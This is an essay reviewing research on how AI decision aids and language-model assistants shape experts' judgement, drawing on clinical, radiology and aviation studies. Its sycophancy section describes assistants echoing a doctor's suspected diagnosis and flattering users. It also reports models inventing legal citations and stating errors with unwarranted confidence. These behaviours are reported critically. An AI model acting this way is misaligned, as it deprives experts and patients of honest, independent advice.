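Deciding which evidence to show can influence an expert as much as a recommendation does, even if all the evidence is true. In the invented skin clinic, a lesion with an irregular edge and even colour has a 15 percent chance of being malignant. A rational doctor would estimate 31 percent if the program showed her only the irregular edge, and 4 percent if it showed her only the even colour. If she referred every patient with a risk above 20 percent, she would refer this patient to a surgeon in the first case but not in the second.

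In the experiments, aids influenced experts through what they marked or mentioned. When Hamburg closed, Berlin was a sensible alternative, and seven of the eight pilots with the baseline version chose it. The aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although the pilots considered the runway safe. Several found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. Continuous support recommended no airport, but its colours still made some look better than others. The sepsis program influenced physicians just by mentioning diuretics, whatever other information it gave about the treatment.

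Evidence can also amount to a hidden recommendation. In the house-price experiment, the AI based its predictions on the same evidence that participants saw, so anyone who compared the bars for the three prices could usually work out which one it had predicted. This may be why people using the evaluative design still agreed with more than half of its wrong predictions.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that experts keep full control as long as nobody tells them what to do, but it does not show that evidence steers people as much as recommendations do. In the pilot study, fewer people made the Hanover mistake with coloured marks than with recommendations, and in the word puzzles, evidence changed people's thresholds less than explained recommendations did. Both results support Miller's view, though neither is conclusive. A physician can also use a cue to argue for the opposite of what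 it seems to suggest, as with the heart valve disease.

An aid's choice of which diagnoses to show can be harder to resist than a verdict. An expert who sees "basal cell carcinoma" can disagree with it, but she may never notice that the software left melanoma off a shortlist. An aid could avoid this by commenting only on diagnoses that the doctor proposes, as Prudence does. However, it could not then help a doctor who has not thought of the right one. To help her, it would have to suggest diagnoses, which would influence what she considers.

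A better aim is to make the steering visible and easy to check. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital used it with nine infants, and saw its estimate only after deciding on further care. At first it gave a single percentage. One clinician, who was less sure that a baby was healthy than the percentage suggested, asked to see what it was based on. The developers added a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of the video, so clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk.

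The AI gave a risk of 76 percent for one infant whom the clinicians considered low-risk. The lead clinician wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The graph had directed them to particular moments, which they could judge for themselves. Sporsem and colleagues report that this made the clinicians trust the system. With nine infants and no later diagnoses, the study cannot show that it made them more accurate, and an extra examination burdens a family if the AI was wrong.

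The graph worked as evidence because the whole video was still available. An aid for skin lesions could similarly let the doctor open any diagnosis, including those it rates as unlikely, and show the evidence against each option as prominently as the evidence for it. It could also list the findings it left out. These features would not have stopped pilots from reacting to a red mark they knew was unimportant, so designers also need to measure how strongly a display steers people.

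Varying the display at random could show whether mentioning a treatment helps doctors think or works like a recommendation. In simulated cases where the best treatment is known, some doctors would see the right treatment mentioned, some would see a plausible but worse one, and some would see neither. If doctors chose the right treatment more often when they saw it, and mostly ignored the worse one, the cue would be helping them think. If they chose both equally often, it would be working like a recommendation, and probably a less noticeable one.

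## How conversational assistants should present answers to experts

In most of the experiments so far, a designer decided in advance what the aid would show. A conversational assistant built on a language model writes a new answer to every question, so the same system can recommend a diagnosis, criticise the doctor's own or lay out the evidence, depending largely on what she asks. She can get the kind of critique that QMR offered without learning a special vocabulary, but she can just as easily get a verdict on almost anything.

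### Fluent answers with no track record

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that people may mistake a polished answer for a reliable one. Language models state errors in the same fluent prose as facts, and they imitate experts' assertive phrasing, orderly structure and use of citations. Lawyers once filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented, although anyone could have checked whether the cases existed.

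Assistants also answer questions of every kind, whereas a sepsis model produces nothing about a rash, so a doctor cannot misuse it for one. An assistant that has been right about drug doses will sound equally sure about a rare skin disease, although its earlier success is weak evidence that it is right about the disease. Ibrahim and colleagues call the resulting impression an illusion of universal competence.

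A hospital can test a sepsis model on thousands of past patients because doctors use it to answer the same question each time. Doctors ask an assistant different questions in different words, and its developer may replace the underlying model from one month to the next. This makes the generality problem worse, because it is unclear which earlier answers should count towards the assistant's track record.

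Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing the individual recommendation instead. Suppose an assistant recommends drug A over drug B. Software would then run four tests:

1. Repeat the question in the same words.
2. Change something that should not matter, such as which drug the question names first.
3. Add a relevant detail, such as poor kidney function.
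4. Move to a related situation, such as the same choice for a much older patient.

A recommendation that changes on repetition or rewording gets the lowest grade. One that changes only when the software adds details is graded "conditional", and one that stays the same in all four tests gets the highest grade. On 100 questions, people also tended to agree independently on the recommendations with higher grades, and the link was statistically significant for six of seven models.

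A model can recommend the wrong drug however the question is worded, so a stable answer isn't necessarily accurate. The tests are better at identifying answers the doctor shouldn't rely on. They could also show her what to check. If the recommendation switches to drug B for patients with poor kidney function, the switch may be medically correct, and she knows to look up the patient's kidney tests.

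### More confidence and less accuracy

Most participants in the recent experiments on conversational assistants were non-experts, mainly crowd workers and some volunteers at a university laboratory. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice from ChatGPT misled trained physicians, which suggests that experts are susceptible too. However, the figures below may not apply to them.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in some conditions they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows the experiment in which participants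 saw a reminder of these stakes before every question.

| Response | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right answer | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when people could consult the AI and had no money at stake.

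Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not delegating sensibly, because the tool was unreliable. But participants could not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. Three newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, so trusting a chatbot on film trivia may be a reasonable habit that failed here. The experiments show that an available answer can make people confident even when it is wrong, but not how often this happens with an assistant that is usually right.

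*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment at the Wharton School that varied whether a chatbot's advice was right. Participants tried seven puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball puzzle, and some could consult the chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people without it (77 percent compared with 65 percent), although about half of its answers were wrong.

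Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Some would probably have made the same error alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to find intuitive. Others may have examined its rationale and found it convincing. The 79.8 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often participants surrendered in these cases.

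The chatbot also raised accuracy overall. Averaged over equal numbers of right and wrong chatbot answers, people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, 5 points more than people without it. At these rates, it would have lowered accuracy only if it had been wrong more than about 64 percent of the time. The larger concern is that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy.

Paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also followed right advice slightly more often. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as important for anyone who manages people, but managers and doctors seldom learn within seconds whether they were right.

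Fluent prose can also make omissions harder to notice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip, with optional advice from GPT-4. The researchers had deleted one key step from each piece of advice. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the deleted step. In a second experiment, which assigned the advice at random, receiving it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. A doctor could likewise overlook a step missing from an otherwise sensible treatment plan.

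Greater trust does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donation decisions did not differ between the groups. A donation depends on values that people may already hold firmly, whereas someone facing a puzzle or an obscure film question often has no firm prior opinion.

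### Asking for verdicts without noticing

An expert can turn a flexible assistant into an oracle by how she phrases her question. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) classified the personal questions that people ask language models in *LLMs as Oracles*. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants the model to judge, while someone who asks what might affect whether the criticism was fair keeps the judgement for themselves. Similarly, people can ask the model to choose a course of action or to set out the options.

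Fifty-two people donated about 140,000 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages asking for a verdict grew over the period. Only 12 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI in this way.

Questions about relationships and careers often have no correct answer, so an assistant's verdict replaces a judgement that arguably only the user can make. A doctor who asks for a drug dose has a better reason to want a verdict. The study is more relevant to her as a warning that people can misjudge how they use AI. If doctors estimate their own use no better than these donors did, a hospital should check its logs instead of asking them.

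### Hedges, highlights, hidden answers and sources

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice. Their 400 crowd workers answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answers first, then saw advice that was as likely to be bad as good. The advice came in one of four forms:

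- a plain answer with an explanation
- the same text with a reminder to verify it
- the same text with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases in which the person and the model disagreed.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66% | 44% |
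| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The improvement was close to the threshold of significance and did not recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. Like a fixed "80 percent", such a warning doesn't show which answers to doubt.

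Highlighting does vary with the answer, but it marked words to which the model had given a low probability, and these are not necessarily doubtful claims. A model might split its probability between "likely" and "probable", so that the word it chose appeared in red, while giving a wrong diagnosis a high probability. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. If the LSAT figures held elsewhere, highlighting would cause people to reject more good advice than bad once the model was right in more than about 56 percent of disagreements.

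Withholding the direct answer made people do some of the reasoning. When the advice on the jars left out the final calculation, people resisted bad advice more often (43 percent of the time, up from 15 percent) but also made less use of good advice (67 percent, down from 91 percent). They spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first estimate. None of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy on either task.

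A verbal hedge such as "probably" could work better than a fixed reminder if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. Vardi and Sedoc note that language models often express too much confidence in their answers, and that a model may reverse a recommendation it made with high confidence. A hedge is easier to use when it comes with a reason. "Probably drug A, unless his kidney function is poor" gives the doctor something to check, even if the word "probably" means little.

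Cited sources can help a doctor check an answer, provided she opens them. She needs to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. A real trial in healthy 40-year-olds could support a bad recommendation for a frail woman of 85. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people used many wrong verdicts even though they had easy access to documents. An assistant could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage and stating who took part in the trial.

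An assistant can ask the user questions instead of answering at once. Cheng and colleagues found that language models gave fewer verdicts when the prompt specified that the user wanted to work the matter out. Further training also led smaller models to give fewer verdicts and ask more clarifying questions. When 200 crowd workers compared answers, they preferred the verdicts for immediate use but thought the trained models' answers would better help them develop their own interpretation. The study did not test whether anyone made better decisions, so the case for asking questions still depends largely on the mixed evidence about cognitive forcing and evaluative AI.

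### Sycophancy

These remedies mostly aim to stop an expert from following the assistant too readily, but the assistant may also follow the expert. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. If a doctor mentions that she suspects pneumonia and the assistant agrees because she mentioned it, she may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

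In a hypothetical example, a doctor judges whether each of 100 patients has a blood clot in the lung, and is right about 70 of them. An assistant that ignores her opinion is right 80 percent of the time, both when she is right and when she is wrong. The table compares it with an assistant that repeats her opinion in half of the cases and one that repeats it in all of them.

| Assistant | Agrees with the doctor | Doctor is right when it agrees | Disputes her 30 errors | Assistant's accuracy |
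|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never echoes | 62 cases | 90% | 24 | 80% |
| Echoes half the time | 81 cases | 78% | 12 | 75% |
| Always echoes | 100 cases | 70% | 0 | 70% |

An assistant that echoes the doctor half the time is only 5 points less accurate, but it disputes half as many of her errors. A hospital that measured only accuracy could easily miss the problem. The doctor might also prefer the sycophantic assistant, since it agrees with her more often.

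Some evidence suggests that people do not hold agreeableness against an assistant. Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues rated chatbots as more sycophantic than human advisers, but also more trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues analysed three weeks of conversations between 1,015 people and a chatbot that was sycophantic, challenging or balanced. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4 percent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.4 percent of those to the balanced one. In the sycophantic group, the share also rose over the three weeks.

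These participants were members of the public, and the conversations did not test professional judgement. The nearest evidence on skilled people comes from quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, where one AI's support for a team's wrong answer often kept the team from adopting the other AI's right one. The supporting AI was mistaken rather than sycophantic, but a team that could not tell the difference would probably have responded the same way to sycophancy. Sycophancy would probably do the most damage to experts who already hold on to their first opinions, like the clinicians in the MRI study by Campagner and colleagues.

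Making the assistant contradict the doctor is a poor solution. If it objected to every diagnosis, she would learn no more from its objections than from constant agreement. In the three-week study, participants also asked the challenging chatbot for verdicts more often than the balanced one (5.5 percent of messages).

Sycophancy is a particular problem for evaluative AI, which has to know the expert's hypothesis to critique it. One way to reduce the problem is for the software to first send the model the patient's findings without the doctor's suspected diagnosis, and store the answer. In a separate conversation, it would then ask for evidence for and against her diagnosis, and alert her if the two answers conflicted. The findings should come straight from the patient's record where possible, because a doctor who suspects pneumonia may describe the cough and leave out the swollen leg.

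### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It says they should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, avoid sycophancy, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

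It is sensible to judge experts' reliance on an assistant by whether they would endorse it, since a doctor might endorse relying on one for drug interactions but not for diagnosis. However, this standard is hard to apply without records. Of the 52 people who saw an analysis of their own messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. A model given one question at a time has much less information for making that judgement.

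The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the Model Spec, models should mention uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does, and the facts they give should not depend on how the user words the question. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages isolation and emotional reliance, which is a different concern from a professional's loss of independent judgement.

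The ranking fits the film experiments, where people would have done better with no answer than with a wrong one. But it does not specify how much worse one outcome is than another, so it is not enough to determine how confident a model should be before it drops a hedge. A confident error may do far more harm than an unnecessary hedge when a doctor is deciding whether to operate, while constant hedging may be the bigger problem when the doctor is looking up a routine dose.

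Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what users get. When Cheng and colleagues had commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic choose among three possible goals for the user, they chose "fast answer" for 49 to 58 percent of the prompts. A hospital can make this choice itself by including a standing instruction that doctors want evidence on diagnostic questions and direct answers on routine ones.

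### One clinical question answered in two ways

Suppose a man of 68 suddenly becomes breathless three days after a hip replacement. He has a mild fever, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and his chest X-ray shows a small patch in the right lung. His doctor suspects pneumonia and asks an assistant what to do.

An assistant that gives only a verdict might reply, "This is most likely hospital-acquired pneumonia. Start antibiotics according to your local protocol." The clinician can read this in a few seconds, and if it is right, the lack of explanation does almost no harm. But she can't tell from it whether the assistant assessed other causes or simply repeated her own suspicion. If the patient has a blood clot in his lung, she may not find out in time to treat it.

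A reply written as reasoning support might be: "The fever and the patch fit pneumonia, but the sudden onset fits it less well. A clot in the lung is a risk after hip surgery and could explain all of these findings. A CT scan of the lung arteries would help distinguish the two. Has he been taking an anticoagulant, is either leg swollen, and is his kidney function good enough for contrast dye?"

This version takes her longer to use while the patient is short of oxygen. Mentioning a clot may also lead her to order a scan that he turns out not to need, exposing him to radiation and dye. And she doesn't see the assistant's estimate of which diagnosis is more likely, which could be better than her own.

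The assistant could give the doctor that estimate, and the finding that would most change it, once she has answered its questions. In the flight simulator, pilots who had already prepared with an aid could use its recommendation to confirm their plan. The doctor would have less time to prepare than most of those pilots did, so the assistant should mention the possible clot in its first sentence and let her open the rest if she needs it.

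## Whether experts with AI outperform either alone

Designers who have an assistant set out evidence and leave the diagnosis to the doctor assume that the doctor's judgement adds something to the machine's. If they are right, an interface that protects the doctor's judgement improves care, but if they are wrong, it reduces accuracy, because the hospital would do better by acting on the machine's answer, as the argument from track record implies. Much of the disagreement between supporters of verdicts and supporters of evidence is about whether the doctor's judgement adds anything.

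### The condition for complementarity

An expert and an AI can together outperform the better of the two only if they make mistakes on different cases and the expert can tell, at least roughly, which cases those are. If they always make mistakes on the same cases, neither can correct the other. If the expert can't tell when the AI is wrong, she may lose more correct answers by overruling it than she gains.

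Let e be the number of cases that only the expert gets right at first, and a the number that only the machine gets right. Let s be the share of the e cases in which she keeps her right answer, and u the share of the a cases in which she wrongly keeps her own. Assuming that she always ends up with one of the two original answers, she and the machine together beat the machine alone when

e × s > a × u.

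In the earlier example of 100 cases, e × s was 4 and a × u was 0, so the expert beat the aid by four cases. Now suppose a better model gets 94 cases right, with 3 cases that only she gets right and 22 that only the model gets right. If she still keeps her right answer 31 percent of the time, she corrects about one of the model's errors. She loses that gain if she rejects more than about 4 percent of the model's useful corrections. As the model improves, the same expert has fewer errors to correct, so it takes fewer mistaken rejections to cancel her contribution.

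### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Every row of the table except the first compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

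| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Tasks where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

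People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, looked more promising than choosing between fixed options. The average gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally into a part that needs human insight and routine parts that AI can fill in. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

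The last two rows matter most for experts. One experiment in the collection used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On bird photographs, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, better models could make complementarity rarer, because there would be fewer tasks where people outperform the AI and combining the two helps.

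Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding comes from comparing separate experiments, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely.

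The update also shows that researchers seldom test whether people with AI outperform the AI alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI's performance alone. The rest can show that people do better with a tool than without it, but not that they improve on what the tool would achieve by itself.

### How radiologists misweighted a better reader

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined why an available gain did not appear. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate and with or without the patient's clinical history. The algorithm dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

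The AI's AUROC was 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached 0.88, which means the radiologists had some information the AI lacked. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimate adjusted their own towards it, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the estimate improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

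To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(the radiologist's own odds).

A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Underweighting alone could not have made their judgements worse, because even a small move in the right direction is an improvement. But they also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image, and this could move their judgements in the wrong direction.

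Suppose 15 percent of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist estimates a 70 percent chance for one of them, and the AI shows 40 percent. Because 40 is well above 15, the AI's figure looks like further evidence of an abnormality, and with the estimated weights she would raise her estimate to about 75 percent. But if the AI usually shows at least 60 percent for images that look this suspicious to a radiologist, 40 is mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. The model classifies 22.5 percent of assessments as cases like this, where the radiologist would adjust in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's estimate did make radiologists less accurate in those cases.

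This finding contrasts with the mammography experiments, where readers followed wrong suggestions too often. People can give an AI too little weight overall and still follow its wrong suggestions in particular cases. A design that just makes radiologists trust the AI more, or less, would correct only part of the problem.

### The trial of 50 physicians

The best-known result with a language model is now mainly of historical interest. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

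Physicians had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent and scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it (interval 2 to 30). The physicians given GPT-4 did use it, since all 22 whose transcripts survived had done so.

The comparison favoured the model in some ways. The researchers refined the prompt for its solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own. Clinicians had also already collected and summarised the findings, which is much of the work of diagnosis. In addition, the solo result came from only three attempts at each case. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against reading the trial as support for diagnosis without a doctor. The trial shows that physicians with access to a strong model can still perform worse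 than the model alone, at least on cases that someone else has prepared.

The null result also did not hold for every kind of question. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial, run over the following months, in which 92 physicians decided what to do for patients when no answer was clearly right. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources.

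### Newer models and a diagnostic copilot

Doctors gained much more from a newer model but were still less accurate than the model alone. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 written cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians' accuracy rose from 59 to 83 percent, and intermediate physicians' from 42 to 69 percent. Claude alone diagnosed 36 of the 40 cases correctly, or 90 percent.

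Across 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, the physicians corrected 435 errors and never abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Another 437 diagnoses were wrong both before and after the physicians saw Claude's suggestions. Claude's four errors could account for at most 168 of these (4 cases × 42 physicians). In the remaining cases, at least 269, a physician stayed wrong after seeing the right diagnosis at the top of Claude's suggestions, so the main obstacle here was underreliance.

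The physicians also had little to add to Claude's answers. In 16 cases, most of the intermediate group was right before seeing the suggestions, and Claude was right in all 16. A few individuals may have solved cases that Claude missed. Rare diseases probably favour a system with broad recall, and the physicians could not look anything up. They saw the same cases twice in one day, and no comparison group tried again without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt.

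*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, a copilot listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The study appeared in September 2026, but the consultations took place in spring 2025 and the copilot ran on GPT-4o, so it does not test current models. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the copilot.

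Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they listed the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the copilot and 62.3 percent without, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in their first diagnosis was smaller and could be due to chance. The doctors without the copilot could not consult any references, which may exaggerate its benefit. Consultations with the copilot took about 11 percent longer.

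To measure overreliance, the researchers also ran the copilot in the background during the other consultations. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched one that the copilot rated highly likely.

| Copilot's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the suggestion was wrong, seeing it raised agreement by about 17 points, though a difference this large could be due to chance (*P* = .09). Much of the 57 percent agreement was therefore probably shared error rather than overreliance. Shared error also makes complementarity harder to achieve, because an unaided doctor would not have corrected the copilot in 40 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

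The doctors seem to have had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Assuming that seeing a suggestion never turned a doctor against it, right suggestions persuaded about half of the doctors who would otherwise have disagreed, and wrong ones persuaded a little over a quarter. Even so, the assisted doctors did not perform significantly better or worse than the copilot alone. The copilot also had some help, since a doctor chose the questions in the conversations it worked from.

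### Deferral rules

If experts struggle to decide when to trust an AI, a hospital can set a deferral rule in advance that lets the AI decide some cases and sends the rest to an expert. CoDoC, presented in 2023 by Google researchers and their collaborators, learns such a rule from past cases. It compares how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's confidence, and defers to clinicians where they did better.

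The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 diagnoses by adding hypothetical results for an expert working alone.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Expert right | Who decides | Right under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 460 | AI | 475 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 246 | Expert | 246 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 144 | Expert | 144 |
| Total | 1,000 | 835 | 850 | | 865 |

The rule beats both the expert and the AI, and the expert reads only half of the cases. It still requires the expert and the AI to be good at different cases, but the expert no longer has to judge the AI's answers one by one. The drawback is that no expert sees the AI's 25 confident mistakes in the top row.

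Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for deciding who should check X-rays for cloudy areas of the lung. At each level of the AI's estimate, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI. Even when they gave missed diagnoses an extremely heavy penalty, the best rule involved a radiologist in only 51 percent of cases, usually without the AI's estimate. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate rule reduced serious errors and saved about half of the $10 reading cost per case. But radiologists would be worth involving, with the AI, in many more cases if they correctly combined its estimate with their own reading. The rule therefore partly reflects the radiologists' reasoning errors, which training might reduce.

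### AI triage in breast screening

Breast screening is well suited to combining experts with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany and many other places, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. They read hundreds a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and there are too few radiologists for the work.

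The Swedish MASAI trial used software to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also used the software to help them read the mammograms, so the trial combined triage with a decision aid.

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, the higher detection rate came with 44 percent less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. In the latest results, cancers appearing between screening rounds were 12 percent less common with AI support. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, so the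 reduction does not prove an improvement. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can safely give some cases less human attention. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that some cases need no human attention. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

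*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared software versions on Norwegian mammograms, which gives a rough idea of how much radiologists add to the AI. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, the programme would have missed about 13 percent of these cancers with the old version and 6.5 percent with the new one, so the upgrade halved the radiologists' contribution to low-scoring cases.

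Another arrangement uses the software as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this arrangement superior to conventional reading. It saves less work than triage, but it prevents the AI from anchoring the first two opinions.

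### Better interfaces or fewer cases for experts

On one reading of this evidence, experts have lost to AI because of how they worked with it. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the AI gave its output to a person who made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance. A better design might recover the accuracy lost when orthopaedic physicians saw 269 correct diagnoses and did not adopt them. Other researchers responded to the 50-physician trial by building a version of GPT-4 for collaborative diagnosis, which they tested in *From Tool to Teammate*. Cusacovich and colleagues cite that trial, along with work on training, as a sign that doctors may gain more from structured collaboration than from access alone.

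Many interface improvements have already had disappointing results, which weakens this reading. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. Better joint performance would also be weak evidence if it came only from people agreeing more often with a strong model.

The alternative is for experts to step back from cases where the machine is reliably better. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that AI does well on common cases and fails on rare ones, so automation would leave clinicians with only the hardest work and weaken their expertise. The orthopaedic study counts against the claim about rare cases, because Claude did far better than senior physicians on rare diseases. However, the study used tidy written case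 descriptions, which clinicians do not have when a patient with a rare disease arrives.

An expert using AI can also be the better choice despite being less accurate on average than the AI alone. Suppose an AI alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, including ten missed heart attacks, while a doctor using it makes 60 errors, including two missed heart attacks. Most patients would prefer the doctor using AI. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about settings where rare errors are very harmful.

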